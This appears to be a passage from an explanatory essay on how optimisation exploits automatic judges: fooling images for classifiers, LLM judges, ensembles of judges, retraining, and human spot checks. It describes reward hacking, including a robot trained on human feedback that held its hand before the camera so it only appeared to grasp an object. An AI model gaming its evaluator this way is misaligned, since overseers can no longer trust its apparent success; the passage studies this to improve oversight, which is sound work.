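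Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge success, and their judgements agreed with the automatic test 72.7 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that the test is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot doesn't train on it. But the test still affects the search, because a task that passes goes into the archive as a success and becomes a basis for harder tasks, while one that fails gets another attempt. A test that is too lenient will therefore add tasks to the archive as successes when the robot can't do them.

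### Pictures that only a classifier could recognise

The clearest evidence about automatic judges comes from image classifiers, neural networks that label what a picture shows. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) scored evolving pictures with a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each category, MAP-Elites kept the picture with the classifier's highest confidence score.

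Each picture came from a small network that tends to draw regular shapes, the same kind that Picbreeder uses. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88 per cent, about the same as for real photographs. Many pictures scored over 99 per cent but were unrecognisable to people. The best "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water but did not show a starfish, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons.

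A classifier's confidence in category *k* is exp(*s*ₖ)/Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), where *s*ⱼ is its raw score for category *j* and the sum runs over all 1,000 categories. If one raw score is 15 points above each of the other 999, the confidence is 99.97 per cent, whether the scores are 20 and 5 or 5 and −10. To be classified as a starfish, a picture therefore needs only to look more like a starfish than like anything else on the list. Orange on blue may be enough, because the classifier has no category for pictures that show none of these things.

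Picbreeder's users had already used the same kind of network to breed pictures that both people and the classifier could recognise. So the search could draw recognisable objects, but it didn't have to in order to score well. When the search set each pixel separately, its scores were much lower, with a median confidence of 22 per cent after 20,000 generations. Even so, for 45 categories it found pictures that scored at least 99 per cent and looked like static or something close to it.

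The same three researchers propose a more hopeful use for such searches in *Innovation Engines* (2015). A neural network would take over from Picbreeder's users by recognising interesting new kinds of picture. Their search again used an image classifier as the judge, and some of the pictures it produced were recognisable. A later project used the approach to make recognisable three-dimensional objects with a network trained only on flat images.

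The two results are compatible because the score rewards whatever distinguishes a category from the others. People will probably recognise the picture if that includes the object's overall shape, but probably not if a colour or a repeated texture is enough. A search that succeeds in some categories is useful for collecting striking images, since a person can look through 1,000 pictures and keep the good ones, but it would be a poor way to decide automatically whether a picture shows a starfish.

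### Background knowledge against the search for errors

A judge's output is still a proxy, because the program selects on the judge's answer to a question, and that answer can be wrong. But judges can use knowledge that the designer didn't write down. A geologist would have rejected the absurd velocity maps immediately, and a language model can distinguish romance from horror, which no formula can do. A judge that makes fewer errors than a formula is a real improvement, and the comparison with the cruder judge of opinion pieces suggests that this is possible.

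A judge can become unreliable because its knowledge comes from ordinary examples, and selection moves the candidates away from them. How much this matters depends on whether candidates can adapt to the judge. In the Minecraft-like game, the model sorted a fixed list of tasks, so no task could change to suit it, and its judgement was almost perfect. The stories and pictures evolved under the judge's scores, and the highest scores became unreliable. Zhang and colleagues expect the same of their own method, warning that any model of what is interesting will show faults once a search optimises against it.

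Several of these experiments used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and current models are probably much better judges. But stronger models also write the candidates, and they may find a judge's weaknesses faster. Cheap language models already found some of the loopholes in the AlphaEvolve experiments of 2025.

Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models, in the hope that they won't share blind spots. If three judges each wrongly accept 1 per cent of bad candidates, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one bad candidate in a million. But the errors may not be independent. Some of the fooling pictures received at least 99.99 per cent confidence from two classifiers, even when the two had different designs. Others fooled only the classifier they had evolved against, so a second judge would help but wouldn't be enough on its own.

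### What repeated human checks add

A judge trained only once learns only from the candidates that existed at the time. In the arm task, fresh judgements during the search raised the score from 54.5 to 72.5, because the learned dimensions were updated as the candidates changed. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose retraining their model of interest on human ratings as often as necessary.

Retraining a classifier on the pictures that fooled it doesn't always stop evolution from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures that fooled a small classifier of handwritten digits, added them to the training data as a separate category, and trained a new classifier. The new classifier learnt to recognise the old fooling pictures, but evolution found others that fooled it, and this continued over many rounds.

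It also matters which candidates people check. If 1 random candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, a person who looks at ten random candidates has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one. If a fifth of the top scorers are exploits, a person who looks at ten of those has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The people who rated the stories could see the model's scores fail only because their sample included some of the highest-scoring texts.

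People also make errors of judgment that a search can exploit. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people compare short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. More ratings of the same view wouldn't have helped much, but a second camera would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.
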